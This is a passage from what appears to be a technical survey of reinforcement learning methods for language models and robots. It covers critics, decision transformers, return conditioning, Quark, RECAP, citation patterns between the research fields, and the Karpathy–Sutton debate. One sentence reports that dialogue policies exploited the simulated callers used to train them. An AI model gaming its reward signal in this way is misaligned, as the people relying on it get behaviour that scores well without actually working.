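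These continuations take a lot of compute, so FOCUS chooses the states where another continuation should reduce the critic's error most. It then averages the critic's estimate with the results, counting the estimate as one observation. If the critic predicts a 0.8 chance of success but all three continuations fail, the corrected value is 0.2. The advantage of the work between two summaries is the change in corrected value plus any reward received between them.

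The comparison included GRPO and VinePPO. VinePPO has no critic and estimates values by running several continuations from points within an answer, much as TRPO's vine variant did for simulated robots. All three methods generated the same amount of text per training step. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the scores are percentages on held-out tasks.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
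|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information (BrowseComp-Plus) | 29.7 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Applying laws and regulations (DeonticBench) | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| Finding the code to change, first guess (LocBench) | 62.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Finding the code to change, five guesses (LocBench) | 67.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

The gain over GRPO in searching is solid, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 12.1 points. The difference in finding code could be chance, as could the two-point gain on DeonticBench for a model three times as large, which already scored 73.4% before training. Matching the amounts of text also doesn't account for the training of the critic. Still, FOCUS set $\lambda$ to 0, so it relied on value estimates as heavily as possible, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results on short answers with $\lambda = 1$. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026)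 also develops a critic for long agent tasks.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) improved the critic with an idea from simulated robotics, where a critic can use information that the robot's sensors do not provide. Its critic for language models receives the correct answer, or the other answers to the same prompt with their scores, but the policy does not. As long as this extra information does not depend on the token that the critic is evaluating, it makes the baseline more accurate without changing the average update.

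The experiments used a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. In Sudoku, where the model filled one cell per turn, the informed critic had the solved grid and only had to compare the half-filled grid with it. An ordinary critic has to determine whether the half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. Sudoku showed the largest improvement, and the informed critic had the best training rewards in all four experiments. In one of them, a program-reasoning task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. The evidence is preliminary because each method had only two or three runs and rewards were measured during training.

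Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI acknowledge that the success of simpler methods had made using a critic hard to justify. But they point out that comparing groups of answers slows training, which has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. With a critic, a single attempt per prompt is enough, and their informed critic also worked in that setting.

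## Decision transformers and conditioning on outcomes

A value function predicts how well an action will turn out. Return conditioning reverses this by training a network to predict the action from the outcome. The training is ordinary supervised learning, as in behavior cloning, but recordings of poor performance are useful too, because each one is a correct example of how to get a bad result. Control researchers first tried this with small networks, then adopted the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. Language researchers later used return conditioning to steer what their models write.

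### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed treating rewards as commands, such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time". *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. Its network takes the state, a desired return and a number of steps, and outputs a probability for each action.

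In their smallest example, a program can earn 1 point and stop, or earn 2 points and move to a second state, where its only action loses 1 point. The command "1 point in one step" calls for the first action, while "1 point in two steps" calls for the second. To teach the network such rules, the training program picks a moment in a recorded run and adds up the reward over the steps that followed. It then trains the network to choose the recorded action when given that return and number of steps as a command. To improve, the algorithm sets commands for slightly higher returns than its best recent runs achieved, records the results and trains again.

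The upside-down method beat TRPO and PPO on a simulated swimmer but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the standard algorithms. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each run, the standard algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed completely, while the upside-down method kept much of its performance. A program trained to land a spacecraft also followed commands well, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the returns requested and the returns obtained. Results were very inconsistent when the researchers only added the command to the network's inputs, so they made it multiply other signals in the network, which gave the command more influence on the output.

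### The decision transformer

A transformer reads a sequence and can use any earlier part of it to predict the next item. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded run as a sequence with three entries for every step $t$:

$$(\hat R_t,\; s_t,\; a_t), \qquad \text{where } \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted reward still to come at step $t$. Each return, state and action takes up one position, like a token of text. The network trains only on the actions:

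$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

For continuous actions such as torques, squared error replaces the logarithm. Without the returns, this would be behavior cloning with a memory.

At run time nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a target. If the target for the walking robot is 3,000 points and the network's first choice of torques earns 3, the program lowers the target to 2,997 before the next step. The network sees only a limited number of recent steps, 30 in most of the Atari games. When it saw only the current step, its score on the game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9.

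For the Atari tests, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps, or 1% of the recordings from an earlier program's training. They compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps the values of untested actions low. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
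| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Decision Transformer clearly did worse on Qbert, but its lead on Breakout is uncertain because its score varied widely among the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 97.5.

On nine sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, but Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) lists the same 74.7 for the decision transformer but 77.6 for CQL on the newer version of the recordings. The decision transformer's higher average in the first comparison is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

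In Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, cloning only the best tenth of the recordings averaged 74.0, almost the same as the decision transformer. Chen and colleagues checked whether their method was just doing this kind of selective cloning indirectly. Selective cloning matched their method on the robot tasks. On Atari, where data was scarce, it did far worse, scoring 28.5 on Breakout with the best tenth, so the decision transformer had evidently learned something from the weaker runs.

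The decision transformer had a clearer advantage over CQL when rewards came late. In one test, a program had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and the recordings contained only random actions. With 10,000 recordings, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Cloning only the successful runs did just as well, at 95.1%. Q-learning has to pass the reward back step by step, while the other two methods link the final result directly to every action, including picking up the key.

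### Planning with a trajectory transformer

At about the same time, Janner and colleagues used the same architecture differently. Their trajectory transformer predicts everything in the recording, including states and rewards, so it is also a model of the robot's physics. It divides each measurement's possible values into ranges and treats each range as a token. The simulated walker's 17 state numbers, six torques, reward and return-to-go make 25 tokens per step.

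The program chooses each action using beam search, a standard method in machine translation. It extends several possible futures at once and repeatedly discards all but those with the highest predicted reward, whereas a translation program would keep the most probable sentences. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and then the program plans again.

The trajectory transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine robot datasets, slightly more than CQL. It could also predict 100 steps of a simulated humanoid's movement without visible errors. But choosing one action could take several seconds, far too long for most real robots. A decision transformer needs only one prediction per action because it does not compare alternatives, but it relies on the requested return to produce good actions.

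### When luck looks like skill

Suppose a program can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 or a risky one that gives 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky action's average reward is only 1. But every recorded run with a return of 10 used it, so a network conditioned on a return of 10 will choose it every time. More data does not help, because the network has correctly learned which action came before a return of 10.

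Bayes' rule gives the general form. If $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the recordings and $g$ the requested return, a perfectly trained network follows

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction measures how much the action raises the chance of exactly this return, and average returns do not appear in it.

Asking for a return of 5 would solve this gamble, but *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a case that no requested return would solve. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, and the good action makes up only 10% of the recorded actions. Each action then produces the same number of returns of 1 on average, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. A network asked for a return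 of 1 therefore chooses the good action half the time and gets 0.5 on average, while a method that compares average returns would get 0.9.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested this on three tasks involving chance, with scores scaled so that the best possible policy gets 1. The paper's method, ESPER, sorts recorded runs into groups that do not depend on how chance events turned out, then conditions on each group's average return.

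| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random element | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gamble, which the researchers designed to expose the problem, was the only task on which the decision transformer failed completely. It even beat CQL at Connect Four. Paster and colleagues proved that a network can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the odds of the chance events along the way. A return of 10 in the first gamble does not meet this condition, because it implies the bet paid off.

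Upside-down reinforcement learning trains on new runs that it generates itself. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports that randomness in the environment can prevent this process from settling on any solution.

### How much the recordings have to contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far the policy can fall short of the return requested. Suppose each step departs from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\epsilon$, a fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the recordings from each starting state achieved the requested return, and each of $H$ steps pays between 0 and 1. If the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, then with unlimited data

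$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

With no randomness the shortfall is zero, so asking for the best possible return produces an optimal policy if the recordings contain that return. A little randomness can make this guarantee useless. With ten steps, a departure rate of 0.1% and a target that 1% of recordings achieved, the bound on the shortfall is 10.2 points, more than the 10 available.

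Real datasets are finite, and good complete runs may be extremely rare even in a deterministic environment. In one example with $H$ steps, the number of recorded runs needed grows as $10^{H/2}$, which is 10 billion for 20 steps. Q-learning avoids this because it only needs examples of the individual good steps, which may come from different runs.

The same difference explains why return conditioning is poor at stitching. In the earlier example of the kitchen, hall and bedroom, no run from the kitchen reached the bedroom, so asking for success from the kitchen matches nothing in the data. A decision transformer has a further handicap because its input includes earlier states. When it reaches the hall, its input still shows that it started in the kitchen, and every run in the data that started there got stuck. In a simple navigation test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a conditioned network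 given only the current state could join two halves of a route, but the decision transformer could not. When the researchers added misleading runs from the same starting point, both failed.

In the simulated mazes that also tested implicit Q-learning (IQL), the decision transformer averaged 11.8 over five datasets, against 44.9 for CQL and 63.2 for IQL. It scored 59.2 in the smallest maze and zero in all the larger ones. Janner and colleagues got 84.0 by using IQL's Q-function to guide the trajectory transformer's search, so the transformer architecture did not cause the low scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls poor stitching the central limitation of decision transformers. One of the remedies it covers, the Q-learning decision transformer, uses learned Q-values to correct the returns in the training data, reintroducing the value function that the original method removed.

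Conditioning can still be the better choice when there are few recordings and most are good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the decision transformer beat the value-based methods when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. The value-based methods caught up when trained on 5,000 recordings of an expert policy.

### What changes for text

When a language model answers a single prompt, appending a token involves no chance. If the scoring is also consistent, an answer that earned a high score will earn it again, so $\epsilon$ is zero. Stitching matters less too, because one model writes the whole answer and can be sampled many times, but a long proof may still need steps that never appeared together in one recorded attempt.

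Luck matters again when something other than the model affects the outcome. If a customer accepts a rude offer one time in ten, a model conditioned on closing the sale would learn to make rude offers. Search results and software behavior can also vary by chance, as can the reward if people judge the same answer differently.

Luck can also come, less obviously, from guessing. A model that answers "true" to a true-or-false question it cannot solve is right about half the time. A correct guess will always be correct for that question, but the model has to generalize to new questions, where the same guess may be wrong. Conditioning on correct answers therefore teaches the model to guess confidently. Policy gradient methods have less trouble with this because they penalize guessing when the guess is wrong.

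### Reward tokens and written feedback

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, cite the decision transformer as one of their sources. Quark treats an answer as a single action, so the target never has to change partway through. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a program scores them.
2. The program sorts all the texts by score into five groups of equal size and gives each group its own reward token.
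3. The model trains on texts from every group with the next-token loss, seeing the group's token first. A KL penalty keeps it near the original model.
4. The model writes new texts after the token for the best group, and these join the collection.

Quark's KL penalty takes the original model as its first argument and the trained model as its second, the reverse of the usual order in RLHF, so the penalty is large when the trained model gives low probability to words the original would have used. Quark also computes the penalty exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas PPO typically estimates it from the sampled tokens.

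The main experiment made GPT-2 less toxic, using a commercial toxicity filter as the reward. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Model | Toxic, web prompts | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity, web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
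| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

The same filter supplied the reward and measured the result, which favors any method that optimizes it well. Human judges saw less difference between Quark and PPO. On web prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%, although the paper reports that people rated Quark less toxic than every alternative. On story prompts, they favored Quark by 15% to 8%. Quark therefore did at least as well as PPO on this task, without using a critic.

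*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) applied the idea to pretraining. An automatic scorer marked each sentence or line of code in the training data as good or bad, and the model learned from both kinds. Asking the trained model for good text reduced undesirable output, such as toxic language, by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining. The method also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback, probably because a model that learns a habit from the start is harder to correct than one that learns to associate the habit with a label.

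Two other methods from 2023 made the condition more detailed. Chain of hindsight puts a worse and a better answer in one training text, each labeled with a description such as "bad" or "good", so the model can learn from the contrast. NVIDIA's SteerLM conditions on separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity, which a second model assigns to the training answers. A user can then ask for a helpful answer with more or less humor without retraining the model. Both papers reported that people preferred their models' answers to those of several RLHF models.

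### Starting a robot policy from a language model

Since a decision transformer has the same architecture as GPT-2, researchers could also start one from GPT-2's weights. This was attractive because language datasets are much larger than offline reinforcement learning datasets. *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes that the largest dataset in the standard offline benchmark has about 4,000 trajectories, while WikiText, a modest language dataset, has about 3.8 million sentences.

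Reid and colleagues applied pretrained language models to offline reinforcement learning in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022). Shi, Liu and colleagues reported in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this approach performed about as well as an ordinary decision transformer and worse than CQL. Their own version, LaMo, freezes GPT-2's weights and trains small additions to them that make up 0.7% of the network. It also uses larger input and output layers and continues some training on text.

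The table shows scores on tasks with rare rewards, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The first two columns are for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, each with a different set of recordings.

| Policy | Kitchen, partial | Kitchen, complete | Reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMo | 46.6 | 64.2 | 33.0 |
| Decision transformer | 33.8 | 52.8 | 22.8 |
| Reid and colleagues' method | 20.4 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
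| IQL | 45.7 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| CQL | 0.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 |

Pretrained language-model weights alone did not help on the kitchen tasks, where Reid and colleagues' method scored below the ordinary decision transformer. They helped more when data was scarce. With 1% of the partial kitchen recordings, Shi and colleagues' method, LaMo, scored 11.6, Reid and colleagues' method 9.2 and the decision transformer 0.9. Shi and colleagues also found that better language pretraining led to better control, which suggests that the changes to the network were not the only source of the gain.

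Wang and colleagues made up for scarce data in another way, by having a trajectory transformer generate extra trajectories and train on them. It scored much higher on the walking and running tasks than a pretrained model 80 times its size.

### Conditioning a robot on advantage

The most prominent current use of conditioning is in robotics. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy, built on a pretrained model of images and text, to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, conditions on each action's advantage instead of the run's return:

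1. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An operator may also take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value network trains on all the recordings so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold. Operators' corrections always count as positive, much as DAgger trusts its expert.
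4. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning. In use, it gets the positive label.

In the gamble, conditioning on the advantage is safer than conditioning on the return. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, the average return is 3. The safe action's return of 5 is always above average, while the risky action is above average only in the tenth of cases when it returns 10. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage therefore chooses the risky action 9% of the time and averages a return of about 4.6, compared with 1 for a policy conditioned on a return of 10. It still sometimes chooses the risky action because the estimated advantage includes the luck of each attempt.

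Compared with the same model before it practiced on the robot, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a test that required a shirt's collar to face a particular way, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97% without any human corrections.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with PPO and with advantage-weighted imitation, and both folded far fewer items per hour. The comparison is useful evidence about learning from old robot data, but it doesn't show that PPO is worse in general. PPO is designed for fresh data, and the researchers had to keep its steps very small to make it stable.

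Other robotics groups have started to build on RECAP. *ExToken* (2026) notes that RECAP can use imperfect attempts without a policy gradient. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares RECAP with a method that deliberately puts the robot into difficult situations and records the recoveries, and concludes that the two are complementary.

### Why language models mostly use other methods

Two of the reasons for conditioning in robotics do not apply to text. Policy gradients need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for Physical Intelligence's policy because of how it generates continuous movements. A language model already computes the probability of every token it writes. Robots also have to reuse old attempts, while a language model can usually generate new answers easily.

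Conditioning also makes weaker use of failures. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula from Bayes' rule removes the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in their original proportions. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers alone has the same target, and it did much worse than GRPO for the larger model in Samineni and colleagues' number puzzle. A conditioned model trains on wrong answers only as examples of what to write after the "bad" label. This doesn't directly make them less likely after the "good" label, whereas a policy gradient lowers their probability in the situation where the model will be used.

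Graded rewards have a related limit. If the top label marks the best fifth of a model's answers to a prompt, conditioning on that label can make any answer at most five times as likely, which is a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats from the model that wrote the answers. To go further, developers have to sample new answers, label them and train again, as in Quark. This is the same loop as in REINFORCE, so the method saves little effort. From 2023 on, developers could avoid that loop by using DPO.

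## Why the research communities stayed apart

Roboticists published DAgger in 2010, and language researchers built on the same idea for on-policy distillation in 2023. KL control took about ten years to reach neural networks that generate sequences. These delays suggest that the two communities rarely read each other's work, but they could also mean that the methods had little to offer until language models improved.

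### What citations show

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, measured how isolated natural language processing (NLP) has become. They traced 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 NLP papers and 1.8 million citations to those papers, and sorted the papers at the other end into 23 fields. Their diversity index is

$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. The index is zero if all citations go to one field. If 80% go to computer science and 20% to linguistics, it is 0.32.

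The abstract reports that the diversity of NLP's citations fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the detailed results, however, 0.31 is the diversity of the citations that NLP papers received. The diversity of the work they cited fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08. The share of NLP papers' citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but by 2022 that share was average for a field.

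These figures don't measure links to control specifically. Most reinforcement learning papers count as computer science, so an NLP paper that cites PPO lowers the index, as if it had drawn on a narrower range of fields. Computer science's share of NLP citations rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, and some of that increase may well be citations of reinforcement learning papers. Wahle and colleagues show that language research drew relatively less on linguistics and sociology, which is different from being separated from control research.

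Dialogue papers cited an unusually wide range of fields in 1996, around the time researchers began treating telephone conversations as decision processes. By 2018, their range was narrower than the NLP average. Machine translation, where many early policy gradient experiments took place, was the most insular of the topics studied, with 65.7% of its citations going to other translation papers.

### People who worked on both

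The two communities were never completely separate. Researchers in both published at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where Christiano and colleagues presented a paper on robots and Atari games in 2017. Three of that paper's six authors (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) also wrote the 2019 paper that applied its method to GPT-2. Several other researchers also moved from robots and games to language models.

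| Researcher | Control and games | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Rewards from human comparisons, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019; InstructGPT, 2022 |
| Jan Leike | Rewards from human comparisons, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
| John Schulman | TRPO, 2015; PPO, 2017 | InstructGPT and reward model overoptimization, 2022 |
| Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine | Implicit Q-learning, 2021 | Its adaptation to text, 2022 |

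For RLHF, the transfer ran largely through a few people, most of them at OpenAI. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in the same year it released GPT-2, so it had expertise in both robotics and language models. That group developed the combination of a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO that became standard.

Language researchers could learn about the policy gradient from published work. REINFORCE had been in the literature since 1992, and teams at Facebook, IBM and Google all tried versions of it on text in 2015 and 2016. They got modest gains, so ignorance of reinforcement learning alone probably doesn't explain the delay.

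### Why the methods spread slowly

Separate venues and benchmarks are the most obvious reason the communities stayed apart. Roboticists tested their methods on simulated walkers and translation researchers scored theirs with BLEU, so success in one field was hard to interpret in the other. In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues still named the lack of shared benchmarks as an obstacle. But researchers in both fields could see each other's results at general conferences, so this separation can explain slow adoption better than it can explain weak results.

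The fields also had different sources of training data. Robotics and control researchers could run unlimited trials in a simulator, but the simulator didn't provide examples of good behavior, so reinforcement learning suited them. Language researchers had huge amounts of web text, which suited supervised learning but couldn't show how a reader would react to a new sentence. Dialogue researchers who built simulated callers to provide such reactions found that their policies exploited the simulation.

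*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes the same mismatch from the other direction. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented many of reinforcement learning's basic methods. In their account, reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but never progressed to open-ended ones. Models trained on human text could handle a far wider range of tasks, and researchers "largely discarded" learning from experience in favor of these models.

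Reinforcement learning's reputation for instability also helped keep the communities apart. Choshen and colleagues' doubts about using it for translation gave language researchers a specific reason for caution. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* notes problems within reinforcement learning itself, where evaluations were prone to statistical mistakes and nobody had documented well why the successes worked.

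Meanwhile, plain pretraining kept succeeding. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* recounts how Yann LeCun, at the NeurIPS conference in 2016, compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. For several years this was also sound advice about where to spend money. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, with the same next-token loss.

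Hardware and software made it harder to work in both fields. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI trained on human comparisons had about 136,000 times as many weights as the walker policy in the PPO benchmark, and PPO needs several such networks in memory. In an interview reported by 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), Levine points out that roboticists, unlike people who work on language or vision, have to deal with a whole system, including its wiring, power supply and motors.

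Of these explanations, pretraining best accounts for the timing. Ranzato and colleagues' translation network learned nothing from REINFORCE when it started from random weights, and OpenAI applied human comparisons to GPT-2 within months of developing it. Until a model could write a decent answer by itself, there were few good outputs to reward. Pretraining's success also reduced demand for other methods, so it delayed the transfer as well as making it possible. The other causes probably slowed the transfer slightly. This ranking is a judgment based on the order of events, because we can't test what would have happened if the conferences had been better connected.

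### What the separation cost

One result of the separation was that the two fields used different names for the same ideas. Language model researchers came to call compounding errors "exposure bias" and behavior cloning with the correct history "teacher forcing". Researchers who used the new names did not necessarily overlook the older work. Thinking Machines Lab credits DAgger for on-policy distillation, and the DPO paper cites reward-weighted regression from robotics. But the different names make it hard for newcomers to find the earlier results.

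Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behavior, is a clearer case of neglect. It is closely related to fitting a reward model, yet in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick found "little mention" of it in the RLHF literature of 2023. They attribute this to the way RLHF developed, as engineers settled on a procedure that was stable enough to use. Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning had long known that many different rewards can explain the same behavior. This is a useful warning for anyone who fits a reward to comparisons and then uses it to train a policy whose answers are unlike those in the data. The neglect has since eased a little. In 2024, for example, Rafailov and colleagues analyzed DPO as inverse reinforcement learning.

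Clay and colleagues think the need for expertise in both fields has led to misunderstandings. One of their examples is the finding that random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics, which looks less mysterious to someone used to asking which actions a policy explores. Their explanation is that a model samples its most probable answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers more than others. This can help on a narrow set of mathematics problems that the model already tends to get right, but on a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the model's output less predictable and damaged its abilities.

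Their other example is less convincing. They write that classical reinforcement learning had already shown that a dense reward can teach entirely new behavior, and that recent papers on language models were wrong to doubt this. In their view, only sparse rewards limit a model to what it can already do. But a robot can build up to walking through small changes in torque, and text offers no equally smooth route. They also designed their dense reward for mathematics around a single problem. Experience with control may therefore not carry over to most language tasks.

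The most measurable harm came from copying methods without adapting them. For example, developers kept the robotics setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ for long chains of reasoning. Anyone who remembered that roboticists had chosen that value to limit noise over a few dozen steps would have had reason to doubt it for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

### Is it really reinforcement learning?

The two traditions still disagree about whether training a language model with rewards is reinforcement learning in the full sense. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that it was not in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. AlphaGo was trained on the actual goal of winning at Go. Karpathy wrote that training it with RLHF would have meant showing people two board positions, asking which they preferred, and training the program to score well on a model of their preferences, and that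 the resulting program would not have played nearly as well.

In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. OpenAI released o1 the following month. By December 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as the new major stage of development. His original objection still applies wherever success is a matter of opinion, as in his example of summarizing an article, which still has no equivalent of winning a game. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM* reports that his doubts persisted even as reasoning models advanced.

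Others object to the structure of the problem. Samineni and colleagues call the usual formulation "degenerate" because the state is only a record of past actions and every token shares one reward. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights before and after training and concludes that supervised and reinforcement learning are effectively equivalent because they change the weights in very similar patterns. That conclusion goes too far, because two runs can change a network's weights in the same general pattern and still teach it different things. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training made models forget much more than reinforcement learning did.

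Classical reinforcement learning has value functions to predict distant rewards, methods for exploration, models of how the world responds to actions, and ways to plan over long periods. Silver and Sutton complain that RLHF bypassed much of this by relying on human judgment and human data. Their point about value functions is too strong for PPO, which trains a critic, but it fits GRPO and most later methods.

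Silver and Sutton also distinguish between rewards based on a person's opinion of an action and rewards based on its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste, whereas someone who eats it can report how it tasted. If raters fail to appreciate an answer that would have worked, it gets a low reward, and a policy trained on their opinions cannot discover that it works. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measurements such as exam results, heart rates or the strength of a new material. They would let users' feedback adjust how a program combines these measurements, so that a badly chosen goal could be corrected along the way. They acknowledge that the program's goals still might not match its users' goals.

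They define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, though, and much of today's training fits that definition. They cite DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the change they hope for has begun. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, which left human examples as only 0.1% of its proofs.

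Sutton took a harder line in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that pretraining teaches a model what a person would say, but never what will happen as a result. He said that predicting text is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He therefore rejected the idea that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a useful head start. He also said the two ways of thinking can easily "lose the ability to talk to each other".

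Patel objected that a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad must in some sense have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case, closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves. When Patel asked why researchers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience, Sutton cited his own 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton said that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but that those who did had always become locked into it.

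According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), Karpathy replied in October 2025 and agreed that people shape language models at every stage, by choosing the data and designing the rewards. But he argued that animals are poor evidence for learning from scratch, because evolution gives them many of their abilities before birth. He suggested that pretraining might be a crude substitute for evolution. He considered it an open question, and one worth pursuing, whether a system could learn everything from its own interaction with the world.

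Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. This is nearly right, but a model rewarded for guessing the next token would learn very slowly from tokens to which it assigns a low probability, because it would rarely guess them. In pretraining, a model can learn rare facts because the text supplies the right token every time.

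The argument is partly about what to call reinforcement learning and partly about what to build. GRPO trains a model by trial and error using a reward, so it is reasonable to call it reinforcement learning, even if it uses few of the field's tools. Sutton wants a program that keeps learning throughout its life, and a model whose weights stay fixed after release does not do that, whatever algorithm produced it. On whether learning needs a head start, the experiments on language models so far favor Patel, since training on sparse rewards fails when the starting model never succeeds. Those experiments cannot rule out a future method that learns without a head start.

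Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to pursue their alternative. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised around one billion dollars in its first funding round. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. It also reports that Sutton now takes a milder view of language models, saying they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

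### Robots built on language models

While this argument continued, roboticists were adopting language models as components. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, made the vision-language-action model widely known. The company took models pretrained on images and text from the web and continued training them on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations. RT-2 outputs each movement of the robot arm as a short string of whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for each direction of movement and rotation and one for the gripper. Because the actions are represented as tokens, the model can be trained with the same next-token loss as a language model. In situations that the robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web pretraining.

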